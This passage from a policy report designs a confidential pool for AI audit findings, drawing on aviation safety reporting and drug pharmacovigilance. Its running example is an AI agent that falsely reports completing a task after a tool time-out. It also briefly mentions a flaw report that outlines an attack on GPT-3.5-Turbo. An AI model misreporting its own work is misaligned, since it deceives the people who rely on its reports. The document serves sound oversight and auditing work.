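- protect its own systems as a likely target for attackers
- send out useful warnings quickly, even if they are incomplete
- discourage free-riding through fees, expected contributions, or reporting duties tied to access.

These rules would suit auditors well, and the last is close to the access rule in the example above. But the agenda lists developers, major users of AI and governments as the participants and leaves out auditors. This is surprising because three of its authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells audits and has been one of OpenAI's outside testers. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring the firm business.

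Gruetzemacher and colleagues did include auditors in the consortium of evaluators and developers they proposed in 2023. They complained that evaluators had no easy way to tell one another about dangerous capabilities or faulty methods except through personal contacts and published papers. The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the AEF-1 standard, now has some of the members such a consortium would need. Its twelve member organizations include METR and Transluce, but it does not appear to run a channel for confidential findings.

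| Candidate | Status in early December 2026 | Open to auditors? | Covers failures that aren't attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI-ISAC | Planned, with no known opening date | Not yet clear | Probably not; the plan is about security threats |
| Existing ISACs | Operating | Perhaps, if they belong to the sector | Not as IT-ISAC describes its AI work |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Operating | Not yet | Some, such as dangerous capabilities |
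| Center proposed by Gekker and colleagues | Proposal | Not mentioned | Yes |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Operating, but without a sharing channel | Yes | It could, since its members study them |

The AI Evaluator Forum looks like the best starting point because its members already agree on some standards. It would also have to admit auditors like B and C, who examine a hospital group and an insurer. They may have little in common with research groups that test frontier models, but without them the pool would miss failures that appear only in customers' products.

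### Who should run it

The Forum's members have their own critics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties between evaluators, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also give to these charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously worked for OpenAI and for one of the charities. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator with similar ties to oil companies.

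Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, but says the structure would still undermine public trust. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who raised the same concern in 2023, offer a different defense, which is that few people have the skills to evaluate these models and those who do often know one another. Some evaluators also criticize developers openly, as Apollo Research did over its access at OpenAI. The ties Bak-Coleman documents don't show that money has changed any finding. They still meet the test in METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, if knowing about them would make a reasonable outsider trust an assessment materially less.

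These ties would matter more at a sharing center than at a single auditor. The center's analysts would decide in private which reports described the same anomaly and how serious it was, and outsiders couldn't read the logs to check their work. The public might suspect analysts of going easy on a developer whose investors had funded their previous employer. Developers would worry that an analyst might reveal too much to friends at a rival.

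So neither the developers nor the Forum's current members should control the center, even if the Forum starts it. Most of the board could come from consumer groups and organizations that use AI, such as hospitals and insurers. Funders could commit money for several years at a time but have no right to see reports or choose staff. The analysts would still have to come from the few people who understand these models, so the center would need to publish their past employers and funders and keep them off cases that involve those organizations. An outside reviewer who can see the clients' names could check a sample of decisions each year to see whether the center treated similar failures at different companies alike.

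## Why do airlines and pilots report to a common pool?

US aviation has two large pools of sensitive safety evidence, each run by an organization with no stake in the airline business. Pilots contribute to one partly because reporting a mistake can spare them a penalty. Airlines contribute to the other partly because they can compare themselves with their competitors without revealing their own records. AI auditors have no penalty to avoid, so they would need other reasons to contribute.

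### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but airlines had no system for passing such warnings to one another, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

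The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a reporting program in 1975. It asked NASA to handle the reports because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

### How NASA handles a report

A pilot who misreads a confusing chart and flies too low can describe the incident on a form, usually online, giving a name and contact details in a section called the ID strip. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.

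If the analysts see a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it, though NASA can't order anyone to act. In 2023 they warned Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X.

The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and choose some records for closer study. They may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the ID strip to the pilot as proof of filing, keeps no copy, and removes anything else that could identify the people involved. After a final check, NASA adds the record to a public database and destroys the original report.

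The phone call would be just as useful to a hub for AI auditors. An analyst could ask Auditor A which software library the model was using when the tool timed out. But NASA can't call a pilot back after it has returned the strip, and a hub's analysts might not know what to ask until a second auditor reported the same failure months later. The hub would need a way to reach the first auditor even if its analysts no longer knew who that was.

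### What the immunity covers

The FAA may still learn of the pilot's mistake from another source, such as a controller, and find that the pilot broke a rule. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), however, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
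- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reporters' identities, and not to use the reports in enforcement unless they involve crimes or accidents. It says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

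This immunity is narrow, since the FAA waives only its own penalties. But those penalties can end a career, and the 10-day limit gives pilots a reason to report quickly.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. Most reporters no longer write to NASA directly. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected airlines to forward 107,100 of about 126,000 reports a year from their own internal systems. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. An AI pool would probably spend much more per report, because it would receive far fewer reports and its analysts would have to run tests. But it could also let auditors forward reports from their internal systems, so that they wouldn't have to write up each anomaly twice.

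### How competing airlines pool their data

The second pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), collects evidence from companies. The FAA started it in 2007 and chose MITRE, a nonprofit that runs government research centers, to operate it. Airlines send MITRE flight-recorder data and reports in which employees admit mistakes under a promise that they won't be punished. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), airlines remove details that identify the crew and company before sending anything. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes an early design that let analysts search combined data across private servers without first collecting it in one place.

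An airline can log in to see its own results next to combined figures for similar airlines, but not a named competitor's results. If its crews get far more ground-proximity warnings than average, it can look into why. A board of government, airline, manufacturer and union representatives must approve every analysis. Twice a year, more than 500 airline safety professionals meet privately to exchange lessons.

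The FAA doesn't let its inspectors use the confidential data to oversee airlines. In 2013, only about 70 FAA accounts could access it, mostly for people who helped run the program or worked on joint safety projects. When the inspector general surveyed inspectors and analysts, 74% of those who knew about ASIAS said national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to give inspectors such trends by the end of 2010. In a follow-up audit, DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still didn't have them.

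These limits probably helped persuade airlines to join. Membership grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, and by September 2020 the 41 members accounted for 99% of airline operations, by the FAA's count. After a fatal crash in 2009, the FAA also pressed airlines to start the underlying reporting programs, so the limits weren't the only reason they joined.

### Does pooling make flying safer?

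There is good evidence that both pools have helped people find hazards, but little evidence of how many accidents they have prevented. NASA credits ASRS reports with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, but NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency doesn't verify the reports. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one problem may only mean that more pilots have heard of it.

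The best example from ASIAS closely resembles what AI auditors would want to do. Pilots in Northern California were getting ground-proximity warnings when they weren't in danger. Analysts studied the pattern and used it to find other parts of the country with frequent warnings, and the FAA then worked to reduce the warnings. But of the 76 safety improvements that a joint government and industry team had identified between 2007 and 2013, only 5, including this one, came from the confidential data. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* later put the number from ASIAS at 19.

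McCollum writes on MITRE's website, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, that ASIAS has dramatically improved aviation safety. But US airline accidents had been falling for years before ASIAS opened, and researchers have no good comparison group because nearly every airline joined.

The data was also incomplete and inconsistent. In 2013 the pool had flight-recorder data for only about 41% of airline operations. One airline captured 60% to 75% of its data each month because it lacked staff to download the rest. Airlines put similar employee reports into different categories, so MITRE had to convert those categories into common ones. MITRE could ask airlines for better data but couldn't require it.

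Auditors of related programs found that the FAA was better at collecting reports than at using them. In 2009 the inspector general called the airline employees' reporting program "a missed opportunity" and urged the FAA to build a central database to find trends, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. A similar audit found that the FAA was collecting reports from air traffic controllers but not using them effectively, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012).

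### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner operated by PSA Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then found records of 15,214 close encounters between airplanes and helicopters around the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 (KBIA, 2025). In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

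NTSB chairwoman Homendy told Congress in detail who had this evidence and what they did with it (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026).

| Evidence | What it showed near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports in ASIAS | About 18 close calls with helicopters a year | PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance commands, recorded on the ground | About 15 a month | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor them |
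| The FAA's automated risk detector | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor it; PSA had no access |
| FAA radar data | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of airplanes 5.6 times a month | The FAA did not use it to track close encounters |

The FAA's air traffic branch had access to most of this evidence and still missed the danger. Its automated detector sent reviewers 874 events from the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and they classified none as a near midair collision. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but two aircraft can come dangerously close while both crews follow the rules. Reviewers of AI failures could make the same mistake if they asked only whether a model had violated its developer's policies.

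The organizations flying the aircraft knew even less. PSA belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see the most revealing data. The Army didn't belong and had no program to analyze its helicopters' flight data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision-avoidance commands in airliners, because nobody routinely told them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

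After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the section of helicopter route where the collision later happened, but the FAA never adopted the proposal. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included both the failure to review available data and the failure to act on recommendations. Better sharing might have drawn attention to the danger sooner, but the FAA would still have had to move or close the route.

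Even counting the close encounters was hard. Price (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ASIAS gave investigators estimates that conflicted with later ones, and that aviation had no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB's (2026) recommendations to the FAA called for a definition, a public database of encounters, and a process for promptly notifying everyone involved in one.

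An AI pool could build in all three from the start by defining each type of anomaly by a test, publishing counts, and having auditors tell their clients when a reported failure might affect them. It should also not rely on voluntary reports alone. Pilots' reports suggested a couple of close calls a month, but radar showed aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other more often than that on just two routes. If auditors ran a few common tests in every engagement and submitted all the results, the pool would have something like the radar data.

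### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

| | Aviation | AI auditing | Could design make up the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can protect the reporter | The regulator, by waiving its own penalties | Mainly the client, by waiving its contract rights | Partly |
| Whose failure it is | Usually the reporter's own, or its company's | A client's | Partly, with the client's consent |
| What the reporter risks | Pilots could die in the next accident | Auditors are rarely in danger from the failures they find | Partly, with other rewards |
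| Equipment and data | Many airlines fly the same aircraft and record similar data | Models change often, and companies keep different logs | Largely, with common tests |
| Contributors | Dozens of airlines | A handful of leading developers, but many companies that use AI | Only for companies that use AI |
| Operator | Competes with no airline | No hub exists yet | Yes |

The first two differences matter most. The FAA's promise works because pilots fear the FAA itself. An AI auditor mainly fears its client, and no regulator can waive a client's right to sue or to hire someone else, at least without a new law. The nearest equivalent would be a promise from the client, such as the contract clause drafted earlier. That clause could stop a lawsuit but couldn't guarantee the auditor another contract.

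Pilots sometimes report other people's failures too, such as a controller's confusing instruction, and NASA removes the identities of everyone involved. But a pilot doesn't usually owe the controller a duty of confidentiality or depend on the controller for income.

ASIAS is a better model here because the airlines share their own data. An AI pool could admit clients as members and let each one authorize its auditor to send findings. The hospital group could then learn whether its agent falsely reports success more often than other companies' agents do. That would give clients a reason to want the pool, which they wouldn't have if it were only for auditors.

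Such comparisons would work less well for leading developers because there are so few of them. Suppose four developers see that their models fail a test 5% of the time on average. A developer whose own rate is 2% can work out that the other three average 6%. If two developers shared their rates with each other, they could work out the average of the remaining two. With 41 airlines, the same subtraction reveals very little about any one of them. The pool could start with companies that use AI, which are far more numerous, and give developers only findings about their own models until it could compare developers safely.

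The other differences are easier to deal with. Pilots who report a confusing chart make their own next flight safer, whereas auditors would need rewards such as access to other auditors' findings. AI lacks aviation's standard equipment, but its failures are easier to reproduce. Nobody can safely repeat a near miss between two aircraft, while Auditor B can run Auditor A's script hundreds of times on another company's model. Analysts could therefore check many AI reports by rerunning the tests, which NASA can't do with a pilot's report.

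Finding a neutral operator should be easiest, at least in principle. It should have the independence that a membership center would need and, like NASA, no power to punish anyone. It would also need rules on who could use the evidence. If regulators could use reports to punish clients, few clients would agree to share them. But denying regulators all access would also be a mistake, because the FAA's inspectors went for years without trends that could have helped them. The inspector general's recommendation for ASIAS would suit an AI pool, which could keep individual reports from regulators but regularly send them combined findings that identified no company.

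## How does drug safety find patterns in scattered reports?

A doctor whose patient develops a rash after starting a new drug usually can't tell whether the drug caused it. Drug regulators collect millions of reports of such suspicions, look for combinations of drug and reaction that appear unusually often, and have experts read the relevant reports. AI auditors could use the same method to notice a failure that each of them had seen only once or twice, but they couldn't use it to measure how common the failure was.

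### From a suspicion to a warning

Anyone in the US may report a suspected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive from patients and health professionals, as *The Association between Ranitidine Use and Gastrointestinal Cancers* explains. A serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention requires an "expedited" report, according to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*. In the EU, companies have 15 days to report serious reactions and 90 days to report others. AI auditors have no comparable duty to report model failures.

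The reports go into a few very large databases. The figures for VigiBase and FAERS come from *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026), and those for EudraVigilance come from the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

| Database | Who runs it | Reports at the end of 2025 | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the World Health Organization | 42.4 million | 39.5 million without duplicates |
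| EudraVigilance | European Medicines Agency | 31.3 million | 17.9 million cases, each with its follow-up reports |
| FAERS | FDA | 26.3 million | 20.3 million without duplicates |

Adding these totals would count many reports twice, because VigiBase contains more than half of FAERS. The FDA moved the FAERS data to a broader system, AEMS, on March 11, 2026. The new system's public dashboard showed 32.8 million reports on its first day.

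Someone has to put reports of the same reaction into the same words before a computer can count them. Regulators use MedDRA, a medical dictionary with five levels. A patient's "feeling queasy" becomes the preferred term "nausea", which belongs to progressively broader groups, up to "gastrointestinal disorders". MedDRA also has ready-made searches, in narrow and broad versions, that gather related terms from different branches, as *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes.

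Auditors could build a similar hierarchy of terms. "Chatbot confirmed a booking after a time-out" might belong under "false success after a tool failure", then "false report of a completed action", then "misleading account of its own work". Counting at too low a level splits reports of one problem across several terms, and counting at too high a level hides them among unrelated ones. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favors the second-finest level. It also treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single patient couldn't be expected to choose between them. That would be a good rule for auditors, because one who sees only a model's replies can't tell whether the model ignored an error message or never received one. Analysts could count both together until someone found the cause.

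The European agency's computers then summarize the reports on each active substance every one, three or six months, and staff check the results for signals. A signal is information suggesting that a medicine might cause a reaction and that someone should investigate. Reviewers read the individual cases to see whether the reaction began after the first dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether the patient's illness could explain it. The formal steps in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* are validation, confirmation, prioritization and assessment.

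Few potential signals reach the EU's drug safety committee. In 2025 staff at the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 of them, 68% from screening EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, and most of the others from scientific literature. They closed about three quarters and sent 33 to the committee, which received another 27 from national regulators. Of those 60, 26 led to changes in the information given to doctors and patients, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and one led to a full review of the product. The committee was still working on the other 21 at the end of the year.

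A hub for AI auditors would need people to do this sifting, and it probably shouldn't rely on clients for it. In a pilot that began in 2018, the EU asked drug companies to monitor EudraVigilance for signals involving certain substances. By the end of 2025, companies had sent 61 signals on their own initiative. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed only one. The companies may have had little reason to look hard, or regulators may have found the signals first.

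### The proportional reporting ratio

Disproportionality analysis asks whether a problem makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis described in 2001. It needs four counts:

| | Reports of this problem | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| This product | a | b |
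| All other products | c | d |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. A ratio of 1 means the problem makes up the same share of reports for the product as for all other products.

A high ratio can be a coincidence when the counts are small, so the usual screen has three conditions: a ratio of at least 2, at least 3 cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we'd expect if the product and the problem were unrelated. For N reports, it is N(ad − bc)² / [(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)]. A value of 4 or more arises by chance about once in 22 comparisons.

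Suppose auditors have pooled 1,100 reports of all kinds of anomalies. Of these, 200 concern models that share a component, such as the software library in the earlier time-out example. A model that reports success after a time-out appears in 12 of those 200 reports and in 9 of the other 900.

- The ratio is (12/200) / (9/900) = 0.06/0.01 = 6.
- Chi-squared is 1,100 × (12 × 891 − 188 × 9)² / (200 × 900 × 21 × 1,079), or about 21.8.
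- There are 12 cases, where we'd expect about 4 if the component made no difference.

Together, the 12 cases easily pass the screen. But an auditor holding only two of them falls below the three-case minimum, whatever the ratio in its own files. If six auditors held two cases each, all six would miss the pattern. Pooling improves the odds of seeing an anomaly twice and also supplies other models to compare with.

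Analysts could redo the table for anything else the reports have in common, such as a base model, a training dataset or a piece of grading software. If one test had the highest ratio, the test itself might be at fault.

Analysts who make more tables will find more coincidences. Among 1,000 unrelated drug-reaction pairs, about 23 would have a chi-squared of at least 4 and a ratio above 1, though the other two conditions would remove some of them. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* (2026) uses all three conditions and also corrects for the number of comparisons.

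There is reasonable evidence that this kind of screening works. Evans and colleagues applied their method to 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, which suggests that the method picks up real ones. Another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed more investigation.

The European Medicines Agency later tested a slightly different rule on old data. The rule required at least three reports and a ratio whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1. (In the audit example, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 14.) It would have revealed about 54% of important side effects earlier than routine methods did, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010). Routine methods are still worth keeping because the rule would not have revealed the other 46% earlier.

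The agency has also found that the choice of thresholds matters more than the choice of formula. Low thresholds give earlier warnings but overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Auditors would probably want lower thresholds for dangerous anomalies than for annoying ones. They also couldn't wait years for cases to accumulate, because developers may have replaced the model by then.

### What can mislead the method

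The next table shows four changes to the audit example. In the first three, the component's real effect on the anomaly is the same for each model that has it, and only the reports differ.

| What changes | With the component | Without it | Ratio | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 200 | 9 of 900 | 6.0 | 21.8 |
| Two thirds of all reports never arrive | 4 of 67 | 3 of 300 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
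| Eight of the 12 cases are duplicates | 4 of 192 | 9 of 900 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| An unrelated model prompts 45 more reports of the anomaly | 12 of 200 | 54 of 945 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| Models with the component have fewer other problems | 12 of 50 | 9 of 900 | 24 | 116 |

*Underreporting.* Most side effects go unreported. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median underreporting estimate of 94%. If reports go missing evenly, the ratio stays the same but the evidence gets weaker. The example still passes with two thirds of reports missing, but with 94% missing, we'd expect fewer than one of the 12 cases to be reported.

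Uneven losses are worse because they also change the ratio. Auditors may not report failures that are fixed quickly, and some clients will refuse to allow any reports. If the developers that used the faulty component were also the most secretive, the component might look safer than average in the pooled reports.

Some reports are duplicates. A patient and a doctor may report the same reaction, or one doctor may tell both the manufacturer and the regulator. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) cites a study of 141 US reports about quinine and low platelet counts, 20% of which were duplicates. Three reports can be enough to raise a signal, so one or two duplicates can create a false one. In 2025 the agency assessed more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements'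 To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes how drug companies had added to the problem by downloading reports, improving them and sending them back.

With audits, duplicates would most likely come from several auditors testing the same model, as OpenAI's four assessors may do. Suppose the 12 cases concern only four models, each tested by three auditors, and the pool has no other duplicates. After analysts merge the 12 cases into four, the pattern no longer passes the screen. The extra reports don't show that the failure affects more models, but they are still useful because three auditors who find the same failure independently are less likely to be wrong about it. European reports have one field for duplicates and another for separate but related cases, and a pool could copy this.

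Privacy rules make duplicate reports harder to find. European countries apply data protection rules differently, so two reports about the same patient may give details with different precision. Auditors' reports about the same model would be hard to match for the same reason if one named the exact version and another gave only the release year.

A news story can prompt people to report reactions they would otherwise have ignored, even if the concern is unfounded. Lawsuits may have a similar effect. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that lawyers sent 2.5% of the FAERS reports that weren't about COVID-19 vaccines, a higher share than in VigiBase or Japan's database.

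If a widely read post attributed false reports of success to the shared library, auditors might start testing for time-outs mainly in products that used it. If 8 of the 12 cases came from this extra testing, the pattern would be as weak as in the duplicates row, even though every report was true and concerned a different model. To spot this, analysts would need to know why each auditor ran the test, so auditors should state on the report form whether they had planned it from the start or ran it in response to a warning.

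*Masking* occurs when one product has so many reports of a reaction that the same reaction to other products looks ordinary. Reports mentioning a COVID-19 vaccine make up 13.9% of VigiBase and 57.8% of VAERS, the main US database for vaccines. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded these reports when they calculated signals.

In the audit example, an unrelated fault in one popular model adds 45 reports of false success. The ratio for the component drops to 1.05, although the component is as faulty as before. Analysts who suspect the popular model can fix this by recalculating without it. In large databases, the European Medicines Agency has had better results from separate calculations for groups such as age ranges or countries, but dividing a pool of 1,100 reports that way would soon leave too few cases in each group.

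The reports don't show how many people took a drug, so nobody can calculate from them how often it causes a reaction. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that people still use the ratio to infer causes and estimate incidence, which can cause unjustified alarm. Similarly, the 12 audit cases might come from 15 engagements or 1,500.

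A product's other problems also affect its ratio. In the last row of the table, models with the component have only 50 reports in total, perhaps because the component prevents other failures. The number of time-out cases is the same, but the ratio rises to 24, making the component look four times as bad. Results from common tests in every engagement would avoid this problem.

### A signal found early and a hazard found late

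The EU approved a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in June 2024. Within a year, regulators had received reports of older people needing hospital treatment after vaccination. In May 2025 the EU's safety committee began a full review and temporarily advised against giving the vaccine to people aged 65 or over. In July it lifted the age limit but advised doctors to vaccinate people of any age only if they faced a significant risk of infection. According to the European Medicines Agency, analysis of EudraVigilance played a central role in assessing the signal. The pattern was easier to spot because the vaccine was new, the reactions were serious, and they came soon enough after the injection for doctors to suspect a link.

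None of this was true of ranitidine, a heartburn drug sold as Zantac. It had been on the market for almost four decades when laboratory tests showed that it could contain NDMA, a probable carcinogen that can form as the drug ages. The FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw it in April 2020. IntuitionLabs, which sells software to drug companies, notes that the withdrawal resulted from those tests, not disproportionality analysis. Later studies have mostly failed to find more cancer among people who took ranitidine, so reports might never have revealed the hazard. Even if it had caused some cancers, a doctor would have had little reason to connect a common disease with a heartburn pill the patient had taken for years.

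A pool of AI failure reports would have the same blind spot. For example, a coding agent might occasionally leave a subtle security flaw that nobody exploits until a year later. If the company traced the breach to that flaw at all, it would probably blame a programmer. Auditors are more likely to catch such a fault by testing for it directly, as the laboratories did with ranitidine.

### Sending the question to the data

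The FDA also has a system, called Sentinel, that can calculate rates. In 2007, Congress ordered the agency to set up active monitoring of drugs, as the Sentinel Initiative's *Drug Studies* explains, and the resulting database opened in 2010. It draws on insurance claims and health records that stay with the organizations that hold them, known as data partners. The Sentinel Initiative's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel* reports that the database had more than 540 million patient IDs from 2000 to 2025, though one person can have several IDs after changing insurers.

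Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new blood thinner causes more bleeding than an old one. The FDA describes a process that would work roughly like this:

1. Each data partner has already converted its records into a common format.
2. Sentinel's operations center writes one program that counts new users of each drug and how many of them went to the hospital with bleeding. It sends the program to the partners.
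3. Each partner runs the program on its own computers.
4. The partner checks the results, removes anything that directly identifies a patient, and sends them back.
5. The center combines the results and compares the two drugs.

Partners also keep ready-made summary tables behind their own firewalls, according to PopMedNet's *Sentinel Summary Tables*. The Sentinel Initiative maintains standard programs for common questions and other programs that check data quality.

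Sentinel's insurance claims data record what insurers paid for, which leaves out many mild reactions. Taherifard and colleagues found that no central database lists all the safety concerns Sentinel has dealt with, that public information about its main analysis system is often incomplete, and that its documents use inconsistent terms.

With a similar system, auditors could have answered the time-out question much better than they could from the 12 reports. The hub would send out one query: "In how many trials did a tool time out, and in how many of those did the model report success?" Suppose auditors whose clients use the shared library together return 82 failures in 2,000 trials (4.1%), and the others return 6 in 1,500 (0.4%). No log has left an auditor's computer, and publicity can't distort the comparison much, because the trials without failures count too.

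To get answers like these, auditors would need to record every engagement in the same way, including the model's version, its components, each test, and the number of trials and failures. That is a bigger change than agreeing on names for anomalies. They would also need a hub to write and check the queries, and a way to pay for it, whereas Sentinel is backed by a federal agency and required by law.

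Contracts would be an obstacle even though the logs stay where they are, because terms like OpenAI's let testers use confidential information only for the client's own work. Auditors would need permission to keep their records after an engagement and run later queries on them. They could also ask for the right to refuse any query that would reveal too much.

Some auditors may not have the records. METR's team at Anthropic works on the company's equipment, so the developer is likely to hold many of the logs. The hub could send its query to the developer instead and have the embedded evaluators watch it run, because a developer could otherwise leave out the logs that made its model look bad.

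The most serious difference from Sentinel is that an auditor may have far fewer clients than an insurer has patients. If an auditor has only one client, its total is that client's failure rate, whereas an insurer's total covering millions of patients reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The hub could refuse to publish results based on fewer than, say, five clients, but it would still see each auditor's answer. Cryptography could prevent this by letting the hub learn only the sum of the answers.

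Researchers can also only query for problems they have already thought of, so they often use both kinds of evidence. *Uveitis in Patients with Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (2026) used FAERS to look for signals that certain drugs were linked to eye inflammation, and nationwide insurance claims to study three of those drugs. Auditors could work in the same order, first using loosely worded reports to notice that models were claiming success after time-outs, then running a common query to find out how often this happened.

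## Can a shared database hide whose model failed?

A database can hide which company a record concerns only if several companies fit the description. Thousands of hospitals and insurers could use AI, so blurring a few details may protect one of them. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and anyone can test their public models. If a record describes a failure well enough for another auditor to reproduce it, outsiders can run the same test on each model and see which one fails.

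### What existing databases accept

Several organizations already collect reports of AI failures, but none designed its system for confidential audit findings. Editors of the AI Incident Database follow Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) and attach news stories, court filings and other public sources to an entry for each harmful event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models find incidents in the news. MITRE (2024), the nonprofit that also runs the airlines' data pool, set up an exchange that gives trusted contributors anonymized reports about AI systems in use. California has a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents. A group of researchers released a demo of FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, on July 1, 2026.

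The last column of the table assumes that the client has agreed to the submission.

| Channel | Who submits | Does the record name the developer? | Could an unpublished audit finding go in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a public source | Yes, if known | No; it normally excludes errors that stay inside testing |
| OECD monitor | Nobody yet; software collects news stories | If the news stories do | No |
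| MITRE's exchange | Anyone | Members receive anonymized data | Perhaps, if the system is already in use |
| California's channel | Large developers and the public | Not in the state's public report | Only if it concerns a critical safety incident |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Usually | Yes, but recipients would normally see the model's name |

California's first public report is due on January 1, 2027, and may show how much people can learn from an anonymous summary. CalMatters (2025) points out that the report won't reveal which models pose a threat. The California Legislature also exempted the underlying reports from the state's public-records law.

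### How FLARE-AI works

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system meant to help people who find a flaw that affects several companies' models and have to tell each company separately. The researchers first compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They then designed their own system with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations.

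The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site rejects the report and refers the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

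The site then creates a file that other organizations' software can read. Reporters can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or choose which developers, security agencies and incident databases receive it. If the report names a model, the site also suggests that model's developer as a recipient.

Auditors could use the same file format, but FLARE-AI protects the reporter's identity, not the developer's. Developers told the researchers that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. A hub would have to remove or blur most of those details before publishing a record. The sample report in the paper names OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and outlines how to reproduce an attack on it. A hub could still copy one feature of the design, which is to send developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information.

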